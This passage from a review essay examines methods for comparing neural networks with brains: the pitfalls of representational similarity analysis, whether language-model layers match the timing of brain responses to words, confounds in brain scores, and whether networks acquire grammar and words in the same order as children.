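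A network can represent one feature most strongly even when it learns another more easily. When Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, even though they also learned colour most easily. Two networks could therefore get different RSA scores because of their architecture, even if both had learned to report the same features.

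More speculatively, Lampinen and colleagues worry that if brains also represent simple features more strongly, a model could account for most of the variance in a brain recording by capturing only those features. The small remainder might contain the parts of the signal most relevant to a claim of human-like processing. But brains probably learn by different rules and have to save energy, so their biases may differ from those of neural networks.

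### The choice of stimuli can create a match

In most sets of pictures, things that are alike in one way are also alike in others. Balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and rounded, while dogs are neither. With pictures of these three things, a system that responded only to shininess and one that responded only to shape would produce similar tables. Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect.

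In one test of representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers trained an image network on ordinary photographs from ten categories. They trained a second network on the same photographs with one pixel altered in each, whose position indicated the category. They placed these pixels farther apart for categories that the first network represented more differently. The second network came to rely entirely on the pixel. It classified the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance on unaltered ones. Yet on altered photographs, its RSA score with the first network was about as high as the score between two networks trained on ordinary photographs. The score was much lower when the distances between pixels didn't match the first network's distances between categories.

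The same manipulation also worked with brain data. Dujmović and colleagues took recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures in eight categories. They added a five-by-five-pixel patch to each picture, positioned to fit the macaques' table of dissimilarities, and trained a network on the altered pictures. The network relied on the patch, which the macaques had never seen, yet it matched the macaque data as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs.

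In these experiments the researchers knew the target table and planted a cue to fit it, which wouldn't happen by accident. Their last experiment is more worrying because they placed the cue without using the brain data. They arranged the pixels by an ordinary hierarchy of categories, with living things near each other and faces closer to faces than to bodies. The resulting network matched human IT as well as an ordinary network did, while random pixel positions gave a significantly lower score. Colours and textures in real photographs may follow the same hierarchy, since cats look more like dogs than like ships in many ways.

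Dujmović and colleagues' conclusion that mistaken inferences from RSA are probable seems too strong, because they also acknowledge that they can't tell whether such cues produced any published result. Their brain experiments also used an ordinary network's score as the target, and a network can reach that target while remaining well below the noise ceiling. But the results show that a network relying on an entirely different cue can match a brain region as well as an ordinary network does, so a high score on one set of photographs can't by itself rule out such a cue. This may help explain why networks with high RSA scores often fail to account for the results of psychological experiments on vision, a puzzle described in *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*.

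Changing the stimuli can expose a planted cue. On photographs without the pixel, the pixel-reading network had a low RSA score with the ordinary network. Cues are harder to expose in natural photographs, because these contain a huge number of features and nobody has a list of the ones to remove.

### Two systems can do the same job with different tables

A low score can also mislead. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four neurons, each of which responds most to one direction, less to directions further away, and not at all at 90 degrees or more. If the neurons prefer north, east, south and west, each of those directions activates one neuron, and all four patterns are equally far apart. If every preference is turned by 45 degrees, north activates the north-east and north-west neurons, while east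 activates the north-east and south-east ones. North and east now share an active neuron, so their patterns are closer together than those for north and south. A simple readout can recover any direction perfectly from either group, even though the two groups have different tables of distances.

Braun, Grant and Saxe worked out how widespread this freedom is in a simple kind of network. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) concerns networks with two layers of weights and no other processing:

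hidden activity = W₁x, and output = W₂W₁x

Here x is the input, and W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the first layer and the readout layer. Only the product W₂W₁ affects the output. If Q is any matrix that transforms the hidden activity in a way a later step can undo, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, but it usually changes the distances between hidden patterns unless Q only rotates or reflects them. For example, dividing System A's colour signal by 3 and multiplying its shape signal by 3 turns it into System C, and a readout with the opposite adjustments gives the same answers.

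Braun and colleagues describe four types of solution, all of which reach the lowest possible error on the training data. The "norm" in the solutions' names is a measure of the overall size of a set of numbers.

| Type of solution | What it keeps as small as possible | Similarity table |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing further | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The overall map from input to output | Almost arbitrary |
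| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activity plus readout weights | Unique for the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | The weights of both layers | Unique for the training data |

The coloured shapes show why keeping the weights small determines the distances in the table. A has first-layer weights of 3 and 1, so it needs readout weights of 1/3 and 1 to report colour and shape correctly. The squares of these four weights add up to about 11.1, and C has the same total. The smallest possible total is 4, reached when all four weights are 1. Rotating that solution gives other networks with the same total and the same distances. Keeping the weights small would therefore move both A and C towards a table with distances of 1 for a difference in shape, 1 for colour and 2 for both.

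RSA reliably tracks function in these linear networks only when both networks are minimum representation-norm solutions or both are minimum weight-norm solutions. Comparing one type with the other gives an imperfect score even when both networks do the same task, because the two types usually produce different similarity tables. For example, when the inputs belonged to a family tree, the minimum representation-norm table reflected the tree, while the minimum weight-norm table mixed the tree with similarities among the raw inputs. With general or least-squares solutions, the scores fluctuated unpredictably as Braun and colleagues moved networks between equally good sets of weights.

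It therefore matters whether real systems end up with minimal solutions. Braun and colleagues show that networks don't need them to do well on new data or cope with noisy inputs, but do need them to cope with noise in the weights. Errors in the readout weights do more damage when hidden activity is large, and errors in the first layer do more damage when large readout weights amplify them. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize the expected damage. Connections between neurons also fluctuate, so brains may be under similar pressure. That could help explain why brains and networks often have similar tables, but researchers would need to show that it applies to the systems they compare.

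Nobody has catalogued every solution for networks with more complex processing, but Braun and colleagues showed that a similar freedom exists there. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. Before the adjustment, the network's table had reflected the ten digits. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit afterwards, which shows how little a network's answers constrain its table. Ordinary training would not produce the elephants, but results from Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it can still shape the table in ways that mislead RSA.

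Researchers also often compare two systems by fitting a linear mapping that predicts one's activity from the other's, but this measure has the same problem. Braun and colleagues found that how well the mapping predicted activity depended mainly on the types of solution the networks used, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

### Where RSA works well

Dujmović and colleagues say they object to drawing conclusions about mechanism from RSA, not to RSA itself. They recommend RSA for comparing hypotheses that predict clearly different tables. For example, a researcher who suspects that a brain region responds mainly to brightness can work out the table this hypothesis predicts and compare it with the recorded one.

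Systems A and C predict such different tables for the four coloured shapes that even fairly noisy recordings could show which one a brain region resembles more. The same shapes are almost useless for choosing between A and B. A set of red shapes would be much better, since B predicts no differences among them and A predicts some. Golan and colleagues have applied this idea to neural networks by designing "controversial stimuli", pictures for which rival models make conflicting predictions.

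A ranking of models also needs to generalize to pictures and people outside the experiment. Researchers can test this by resampling both many times and checking how often the order changes. They should also report the noise ceiling, which is the highest score a model could be expected to reach given the noise in the data. A score of 0.30 is good if the ceiling is 0.35 but poor if it is 0.90.

Researchers can also reduce the influence of differences that hardly matter. Once two patterns are far enough apart for a later step to distinguish them reliably, moving them further apart barely helps that step. Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, proposes treating all distances below a lower limit as zero and all distances above an upper limit as equal. With limits of 0 and 1, systems A and C would have identical tables, while the zeros in B's table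 would remain. Lin found that the adjusted tables identified brain regions and network layers about as accurately as ordinary RSA. In noisy data, the result depends on the limits, so it is best to choose them in advance.

### What a high score licenses

Suppose a network and human IT have an RSA score close to the noise ceiling on 100 photographs. A researcher can conclude that, for photographs like these, the two have a similar geometry, meaning that largely the same pairs of photographs are close together and the same pairs far apart. If other models scored reliably lower on the same photographs, the researcher can also conclude that this network's geometry fits human IT better than theirs.

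Published conclusions are often broader than the similarity in geometry that the analysis measures. Dujmović and colleagues quote a review in which Kriegeskorte wrote that object-recognition networks learn representations "highly similar" to those in human and monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Many authors use such phrases as shorthand for similar geometry, but readers may take them to mean that the network and the brain respond to the same features. Researchers would need to vary those features separately and check that the match remains to support that stronger claim.

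Some philosophers would accept the broader wording. Holists about meaning hold that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations in the same system, so for them two systems with the same geometry have the same representations by definition. That settles how to use the word "representation", but a holist would still need another experiment to find out whether IT recognises objects by their shininess or their shape.

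A claim about processing needs more evidence than an RSA score, which compares activity at one stage and doesn't show how each stage leads to the next. Comparing several stages would help, but *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* argues that standard alignment measures can't distinguish networks that share the same circuits from networks whose combined outputs merely look the same. A high RSA score can still be evidence of shared processing, but how strong that evidence is depends on how well control models score on the same stimuli, including models that rely only on colour or texture.

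## Do language models process words in the same order as the brain?

Researchers have compared single stages with RSA, and have also tried to compare the order of the stages. In the half second or so after someone hears a word, their brain activity goes through a series of changes, while a language model passes the word through dozens of layers. If early layers best match early brain activity and deep layers best match later activity, the two are temporally aligned. Some researchers take this as evidence that brains and language models carry out similar computations in a similar order, which is a processing claim.

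### How a brain score is made

Most of this work relies on brain scores. A brain score measures how well a simple fitted mapping links a network's activations to recorded brain activity. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Record people's brain activity while they listen to a story, and note when each word begins.
2. Give the text of the story to a language model and save the activations of one layer at each word.
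3. Use most of the story to fit a linear map, which predicts the signal at each recording site as a weighted sum of the activations.
4. Predict the signal for the rest of the story and correlate the predictions with the recording.

The correlation in step 4 is the brain score, and neuroscientists call the network and map together an encoding model. A layer can have thousands of activations while a story may have only a few thousand words, so an unrestricted map would fit noise. Many researchers therefore use ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

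‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

X contains the activations and Y contains the brain signals. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

To study order, researchers fit a separate map for each layer and each delay after a word begins, then find the delay at which each layer scores highest. This requires a fast recording method, such as electrocorticography (ECoG), which uses electrodes on the surface of the brain that only surgical patients have, or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Functional MRI (fMRI) is too slow because it measures changes in blood flow, which take seconds.

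### The evidence for a shared order

In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025), Goldstein, Ham and colleagues used ECoG recordings from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. They gave the same text to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019. They tested 161 delays, from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after, and correlated each layer's number with the delay at which that layer's score peaked.

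| Brain area | Electrodes | Correlation between layer and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

In the temporal pole, the first layer peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last about 400 milliseconds after. A layer can peak before the word because its activations also carry information about earlier words, or because the listener expects the word. These figures come from words GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, but Goldstein and colleagues found the same pattern for words it failed to predict and with Meta's Llama 2.

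*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds for other models. The study compared 22 models with MEG recordings of three people who each listened to 10 hours of audiobooks, about 270,000 words in all. It fitted the map in the opposite direction, predicting each model's activations from the brain signals, and called the resulting correlation an alignment score.

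Their "temporal score" summarises the order in one number. They took nine evenly spaced layers of a model, from 10% to 90% of its depth. For each layer, they found the period during which the alignment score stayed within 5% of its maximum and took the middle of that period as the layer's peak time, T. The temporal score is the correlation between depth and peak time:

temporal score = corr(depth of layer, T of layer)

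A score of 1 means that peak times increase steadily with depth, and a score near 0 means that they show no such trend.

| Model and condition | Temporal score |
|---|---|
| Nine models, peak times averaged | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 XL, the lowest of the nine | 0.85 |
| Pythia with 14 million parameters | 0.44 (not significant) |
| Pythia with 12 billion parameters | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, without earlier words | 0.19 (not significant) |
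| Llama 3.2 3B, with 1,000 words of context | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, most predictable quarter of words | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, least predictable quarter of words | 0.83 |

The Pythia models are a useful comparison because their developers trained all eight sizes on the same data in the same way. Most of the nine models are transformers, but Mamba and RecurrentGemma have different architectures, so the result doesn't depend on one design. Untrained versions of the models showed no temporal alignment and had very low alignment scores.

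Raugel and colleagues also tested three bidirectional models, which, unlike a listener, use the words after a given word as well as those before it. Their alignment scores were comparable to those of the larger, newer models, but their temporal scores were much lower and not significant. This shows that the temporal score measures something the alignment score misses. But the bidirectional models were older and smaller, and the Pythia results show that small models tend to have lower temporal scores. Comparing a bidirectional and a one-directional model of the same size, trained on the same text, would better isolate the effect of direction.

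### What the order could mean

A correlation of 0.99 does not measure the size of the delays between layers' peaks. Three layers that peak at 300, 400 and 500 milliseconds get a temporal score of 1, and so do three that peak at 398, 400 and 402. Averaging the peak times of nine models also removes some of each model's irregularities.

The temporal score also depends on how Raugel and colleagues define peak time. Suppose one layer's score is near its maximum from 300 to 500 milliseconds and a deeper layer's from 300 to 700. Their peak times are 400 and 500, the midpoints of those ranges, even though both layers began to match the brain at the same moment. A high temporal score could therefore mean that the information in deep layers stays in the brain longer, not that it arrives later.

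The evidence in both studies is also weaker than the very small p-values suggest. Each layer of a transformer adds a change to the output of the previous layer, so neighbouring layers are similar and tend to have similar peak times. The 48 layers of GPT-2 XL are therefore far from 48 independent observations, and if the peak times drift steadily for any reason, the correlation will be close to 1 or −1. The drift goes in the same direction in three brain areas and across nine models, which is more convincing, though all nine models were compared with the same three listeners.

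The main rival explanation is that brains and models gain information in a similar order but through different steps. A model's early layers mostly carry information about the word itself, and deeper layers add more about its context. A listener likewise has to identify a word before relating it to the rest of the sentence. In "the bat flew out of the cave", one system might retrieve both the animal and the sports equipment as meanings of "bat", then discard the second. Another might start with a vague meaning and use "the cave" to adjust it. Both systems have information about the word before they have its meaning in context, but they use different algorithms.

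Most of the results in the table fit this explanation as well as they fit shared steps, so they do little to favour either one. A model that sees no earlier words has no context to add in its deeper layers, so its layers should show little order. A tiny model extracts less from context than a large one. A bidirectional model can draw on later words from its first layers onwards, which would disrupt a gradual shift across layers from the word itself to the words before it.

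Goldstein and colleagues tested a simpler version of the gradient explanation, in which the early layers represent the previous word, the late layers represent the current word, and the layers between mix the two. Words in the podcast came about every 360 milliseconds, so a shift from one word to the next could look like a sequence of processing stages. They created 10,000 sets of artificial layers by mixing the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers showed a significantly stronger relationship between depth and delay than the artificial ones. This counts against a simple mixture, as does the finding that the order also holds for words the model failed to predict. But it doesn't rule out a more complicated gradient.

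They also built a sequence from traditional linguistics, with separate features for a word's sounds, its parts (such as "un-" and "-ing"), its grammatical role and its meaning. These features predicted brain activity less well than the models did, and their peak times showed no significant order. The lack of a significant order is weak evidence against a gradient, because a test on only four levels has very little power. With four points, even a correlation of 0.85, the figure for GPT-2 XL in the inferior frontal gyrus, has a two-sided p-value of 0.15. Goldstein and colleagues also note that other versions of the linguistic features might do better.

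Even if the order is the same, brains and models produce it differently. GPT-2 XL performs its 48 steps in 48 separate layers, each with its own weights, whereas the brain signals changed over time within a single area. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network, which reuses the same units at successive moments, might be a better model of what each area does.

### A study in three languages found little difference between layers

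Yang, He and colleagues (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Their main model was multilingual BERT (mBERT), a bidirectional model with 12 layers. They calculated brain scores for 416 regions and tested whether deeper layers best predicted regions further from the senses, as earlier fMRI studies had reported.

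They found no such progression. Most pairs of layers had similar scores in most regions, even though layers farther apart had increasingly different activations. The layer that best predicted a given region also varied between languages. The results for GPT-2 in English were much the same. Mistral 7B, a newer and larger model, showed clearer differences between layers, but only in some regions and without a simple progression from sensory to higher areas.

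Yang and colleagues also compared mBERT with FastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context, so "bat" is represented the same way in a sentence about caves as in one about baseball. FastText's brain scores still matched or exceeded those of mBERT's last layer. Because the two models differ in many ways besides their use of context, the researchers also compared mBERT's last layer with the fixed word representations that enter its first layer. In English, the last layer explained something extra in 46 of the 416 regions, while the input representations did so in none. Context therefore helped predict brain activity in only some regions.

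These results conflict less with the timing studies than they seem to. In the *Little Prince* recordings, fMRI took two seconds to make each image. At the pace of Goldstein's podcast, five or six words go by in that time. A single image can't show the order of events in a sequence that lasts half a second. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their study could test where in the brain each layer fits best, but not when it fits best.

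Goldstein and colleagues found that activity within individual brain areas follows the order of the model's layers over time. If one area goes through the whole sequence, an fMRI image, which blends that activity together, should match early and deep layers about equally well. We would therefore expect brain maps to barely change across layers. Such maps are evidence against a different claim, that successive layers correspond to successive areas of the brain.

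Other features of the study may have hidden differences between layers. The main model was bidirectional, the type for which Raugel and colleagues found little temporal alignment. It received only the current sentence as context, about 15 words on average, whereas the temporal scores of Llama 3.2 3B kept rising quickly as context grew to about 50 words. The brain scores were also very low, which left little room for layers to differ. The highest scores, averaged over large networks of brain regions, ranged from 0.016 to 0.038.

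*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that fine-tuning a speech model to predict slow fMRI signals also made it better at predicting fast ECoG signals. The two recording methods evidently pick up some of the same information, but this result doesn't show the order in which the brain or the model processes it.

The *Little Prince* study weakens the common inference that a high brain score reflects how a model combines words. That needn't be true of such data if fixed word representations can predict fMRI as well as mBERT can. Contextual models have outperformed fixed representations on other datasets, though.

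### A control model without any words

A more basic problem with brain scores is that a model can predict brain signals without any information about language. The best-known example concerns an influential 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues. They compared 43 models on three sets of recordings and found that GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity best, reaching the noise ceiling on one set. They also reported that models better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, and that even untrained models did surprisingly well.

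Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, traced much of this to how the study had divided its data. In the largest set of recordings, participants read short passages one sentence at a time. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the fitting and test data at random, a method known as shuffled splits, so the map could be fitted to the second and fourth sentences of a passage and tested on the third. Brain signals change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to language. If a reader is unusually alert during one passage, for example, the signals for all its sentences may be similar, and a model can do well just by predicting similar activity for neighbouring sentences.

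To show how much this matters, Feghhi and colleagues built a control model called OASM. It represents each sentence as a pattern of numbers that depends only on the sentence's position, not its words. Patterns for sentences in the same passage overlap, with more overlap for closer sentences, while patterns for different passages don't overlap. With shuffled splits, OASM predicted the passage data better than GPT-2 XL did. It also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

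The usual remedy is contiguous splits, which keep whole passages out of the fitting data and reduce OASM's score to zero. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, reanalysed all three sets of recordings this way. GPT-2 XL's scores fell but stayed well above OASM's. Among models that use context, the link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain recordings disappeared.

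The choice of split also changed which layers scored highest. In the passage data, early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest with shuffled splits, while middle layers scored highest with contiguous splits. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the activations for the words in a sentence. Any claim about the order of layers therefore needs properly separated training and test data.

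Some simple explanations remain even with contiguous splits. Hadidi and colleagues built another control from the position of a word or sentence and the rate at which words arrived, adding fixed word representations for the passage data. This control accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in each set of recordings, and for nearly all of it in one. Position and word rate alone accounted for at least 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL explained. These features may still coincide with real language processing. For example, activity at many electrodes rises as a person builds up the meaning of a sentence, so position in the sentence partly correlates with meaning.

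Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three sets of recordings. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one used shuffled splits. Slow drifts don't explain temporal alignment well, because a signal that barely changes within half a second would raise a layer's score by about the same amount at every delay. It couldn't easily make the scores of deep layers peak later than those of early layers.

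### Stricter audits

Xiao Jia's *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) proposed L-PACT, a procedure with four requirements, called gates, and tested models against many controls at once. First, the model must predict brain activity better than simple features and the best control. Second, its pattern of scores across recording sites must resemble the pattern found when one brain recording is compared with another. Third, removing a candidate ingredient, such as how surprising each word is, must lower the score where a theory says it should. Fourth, the result is compared with the reliability of the brain data.

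None of the 146 cases passed any of the gates. To test whether the procedure could detect real similarity, Jia treated one brain recording as if it were the model. In one dataset, comparisons between repeated sessions passed the second gate on all nine summary measures. In another, comparisons between different people passed on none of them, so the second gate is strict enough that even real brains sometimes fail it.

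The first gate is also hard to pass because it compares the model with the best of eight controls, some of which retain much of the model's information. One control only exchanges the labels of the layers. If two layers predict the brain equally well, the model can't beat that control, even if both layers contain a great deal of information about language. This control is sensible for testing a claim about the order of layers, but too strict for testing whether a model carries any language-related information. The six models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and 134 of the 146 cases came from a single dataset.

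A month later, Jia (2026) published a milder analysis of the same three sources, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*. In two of the datasets, 67 of 432 combinations of model, layer and measure beat both the simple features and the matched controls. The advantages were patchy, and the models' patterns across recording sites still did no better than the controls. The gap between 0 of 146 and 67 of 432 shows how much an audit's result depends on its rules. Neither analysis tested whether deeper layers peak later, so neither directly contradicts the timing studies.

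In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (October 2026), Rahbar trained Pythia models to represent 627 sentences with the same pattern of similarities found in fMRI recordings. He measured the match with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA. For the smallest model, training raised the score from 0.10 to 0.34. To break the link between the model and the brain, he then trained the same model on shuffled recordings, pairing each sentence with the brain response to a different one. The score against the real recordings still reached 0.31.

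Across three model sizes, the broken targets scored 83% to 92% as high as the real recordings. This may be partly because CKA can be high even for unrelated data. Rahbar had compressed the recordings to 128 dimensions, and comparing two unrelated sets of that size gave a score of about 128/627, or 0.20. The real recordings still scored 0.03 to 0.07 higher than the broken targets, a small but statistically reliable difference.

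This result doesn't apply directly to ordinary brain scores. Rahbar trained the models to match the recordings and measured the match on the same sentences. A brain score uses a model that wasn't trained on brain data and tests its map on new parts of a story, so shuffled targets would usually score close to zero. The experiment is still a good reason to report a broken-target control next to any similarity score, because a reader who saw only the rise from 0.10 to 0.34 would attribute most of it to the brain data.

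### How defenders of brain scores reply

One reply is that the similarity persists under better methods. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that correlations between language models and fMRI data remained after reducing the number of dimensions and with new measures of similarity. The correlations are therefore less likely to come merely from the huge number of activations available for fitting. They could still come from simple features such as word rate, which need very few dimensions.

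Schrimpf and several colleagues have also revised their account of what brain scores track. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues examined models of eight sizes at 34 points during training. Brain scores tracked the models' knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than their ability to use language for tasks such as reasoning. A conference abstract by AlKhamissi (2025) adds that scores rose with skill at predicting the next word only during about the first 2 billion of 300 billion training tokens. The revised account is narrower than the 2021 claim and fits better with the reanalysis by Hadidi and colleagues.

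A third reply comes from an experiment in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), in which researchers trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. These "brain-misaligned" models did worse on language tests, especially those of meaning and grammar. The researchers conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for strong linguistic performance.

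The experiment is good evidence that the models rely on the information that produces their brain scores. This would be hard to explain if the scores reflected only word rate or position. But the training may have worked by removing information about meaning and grammar that both brains and models need. A model without that information would do badly on language tests whether or not its processing steps had ever resembled a person's.

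Some defenders make a more modest claim. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) accepts that nobody built these systems to explain the brain and proposes deliberately changing them to see what happens, much as biologists do with fruit flies. Models can be useful in this way without processing words as people do.

### Which results would show shared steps?

In several trained models that process text from left to right, deeper layers best match later brain activity, and known confounds such as slow drift don't readily explain this. It is still unknown whether the brain and the models reach that order by the same steps.

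A useful experiment would build a gradient without using any of the network's steps. Researchers could average fixed word representations over the last word, the last five words, the last 20 and so on, so that each level includes more context. If this series had a temporal score as high as a language model's, a gradient of information would be enough to explain the result. Using a dozen or more levels would also avoid the weakness of the four-level linguistic sequence.

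Researchers could also look for the property of a layer that best explains its brain score. One candidate is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways a layer's activity varies. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports correlations between intrinsic dimension and brain score ranging from 0.20 to 0.71 across six language models and two people scanned with fMRI. Yang and colleagues found no such match in mBERT, so the relationship may depend on the model. If a general property like this also predicted when each layer's brain score peaks, there would be less reason to infer that models and brains share processing steps.

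Better measures of timing would help too. Researchers could record when a layer's score starts to rise, as well as the middle of its peak, to separate information that arrives later from information that lasts longer. They could also remove what each layer has in common with its neighbours. Goldstein and colleagues partly did this by showing that early and late layers predict some activity that the best middle layer does not. *Back to the Feature* proposes studying the particular dimensions of a model's activity that match ECoG recordings instead of reporting one overall score.

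A study with more listeners could test whether models predict a person's sequence of brain activity as well as another person's sequence does. Raugel and colleagues found similar results in each of their three listeners, but three people can't show how much the order normally varies. If one person's sequence predicted another's much more precisely than any model did, a temporal score of 0.99 would look less impressive.

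The most informative test would compare depth in the model with timing in the brain, word by word. A model might work out the meaning of "bat" by layer 10 when a cave is mentioned just before it, but only by layer 30 when the clue came a paragraph earlier. If the brain follows the same steps, listeners should work out the first "bat" sooner than the second, and differences in depth should predict differences in timing across hundreds of such sentences. Researchers would have to match the sentences for length, word frequency and predictability, since a hard sentence might slow down any system. A general progression from words to context predicts only the average order, so it would give no reason to expect the remaining differences in depth and timing to match.

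## Do neural networks learn in the same order as children?

Developmental alignment is a match between the order in which a network acquires abilities during training and the order in which children acquire them. It concerns learning over months or years, whereas temporal alignment concerns the half second or so in which a brain or a model processes one word. Researchers measure developmental alignment by saving copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and giving each copy the same tests.

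Two learners would almost never acquire ten abilities in the same order by luck, because there are 3,628,800 possible orders. But a matching order is still weak evidence about how either learner learns if some abilities are easier for almost any learner, or come up more often in everyone's experience. For example, two pianists who practise quite differently will probably both master a short, slow piece before a long, fast one.

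### The order of grammar

In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 small versions of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, each from a different random start. Every 100 training steps, they tested each model on 96 linguistic skills. A typical test pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "the boys sing" and "the boys sings". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

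By the end of training, all the models scored above chance on 64 of the 96 tests. They learned these skills in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.74 between pairs of models. Nearly all the skills began to improve within the first 300 steps, but at different speeds, so the models didn't finish the easy skills before starting on the hard ones.

The data on children came from an earlier study by Naama Friedmann and colleagues, who recorded 54 Hebrew-speaking children between 18 months and almost six years old. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words like "what", then relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw". Only three of the 96 tests, one for each stage, corresponded well to anything measured in the children. Of the 48 models, 46 learned those three skills in the same order as the children.

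Evanson and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at about 10⁻³⁶, or (1/6)⁴⁶. That calculation treats the models as independent, but they share a design and a training text, and they mostly learn in the same order as one another. If one model follows the children's order, most of the others will too. The result is therefore closer to a single match, which has a one in six chance of happening by luck.

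The result also depends on what counts as learning a skill. For the comparison with children, Evanson and colleagues counted a skill as learned once a model's accuracy passed 55%. Elsewhere in the study, they required the model to reach 90% of its final accuracy on that skill. By that criterion, verb agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills the models learned, while a skill involving complicated questions was among the first. Evanson and colleagues suspect that noise partly explains this, since a model that never gets far above chance on a skill can reach 90% of its final accuracy by accident. Children were counted as having acquired a construction if they used it in a recording of about 150 utterances, so a child who understood relative clauses but rarely used them could seem not to have learned them.

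The models also seem to have reached the third stage by a shortcut. In "the cat of the ladies is hungry", the verb should agree with "cat", but a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would choose "are". When the subject and a nearby noun differed in number, the models did no better than chance on relative clauses. Their success came from sentences where the shortcut gives the right answer. A larger GPT-2 trained on about 200 times as much text got more than 75% of the difficult sentences right, so the shortcut may just reflect too little training. But the study tested that model only after training, so it doesn't show the order in which the model learned.

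Evanson and colleagues conclude that children and these models share some learning stages but not all. They leave open whether the models' learning order depends on how often each construction appears in text or on how complex it is. The children heard everyday Hebrew and the models were trained on English Wikipedia, so closely matched experience is unlikely to explain any order they share. Complexity could explain it, since any learner has to keep track of more in a relative clause than in a simple sentence.

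### The order of words

Researchers can make a much larger comparison with words, because parents in many countries have filled in checklists of the words their children say, and a database called Wordbank collects the results. Researchers usually define a word's age of acquisition as the youngest age, in months, at which at least half of the children say it.

It is less obvious when a language model has learned a word than when a child has. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, tried nine measures. The usual one is surprisal, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. Other measures test whether the model also gives the word a low probability where it doesn't belong, or how close its predictions are to those of a much larger model. The researchers trained GPT-2 models on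 three collections of text, including one of speech to children, and compared the order in which the models learned 305 words with the order for children in Wordbank data. All the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.31.

Comparing what predicts each order makes the reason clearer. The table shows how much of the variation in age of acquisition each property explains on its own. The figures for models use surprisal and the largest collection of text.

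| Property of the word | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.4% | 61% |
| Concreteness | 26% | 30% |
| Word class, such as noun or verb | 20% | 30% |
| These three plus word length and sentence length | 42% | 62% |

Word frequency almost determines the order in which the models learn words, but by itself it explains little of the order in which children learn them. For example, children hear "the" far more often than "ball", yet they usually say "ball" first. Frequency does help predict the children's order once other properties of the words are taken into account. Children tend to learn concrete words (those for things they can see and touch) early, but the models tended to learn them late.

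Training the models on speech to children didn't make their learning order more childlike. But that collection was the smallest, so Ficarra and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of its amount. They also cite other work in which models trained on images as well as text learned words in a more human-like way. We might expect this if part of the problem is that text-only models get no visual information about the things words refer to.

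Some results suggest a closer match between models and children. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard and said at home, and found that the probabilities the models gave to words correlated with children's learning of those words. But a word that comes up often at home is easier for both the model and the child to learn, so frequency alone could explain the correlation.

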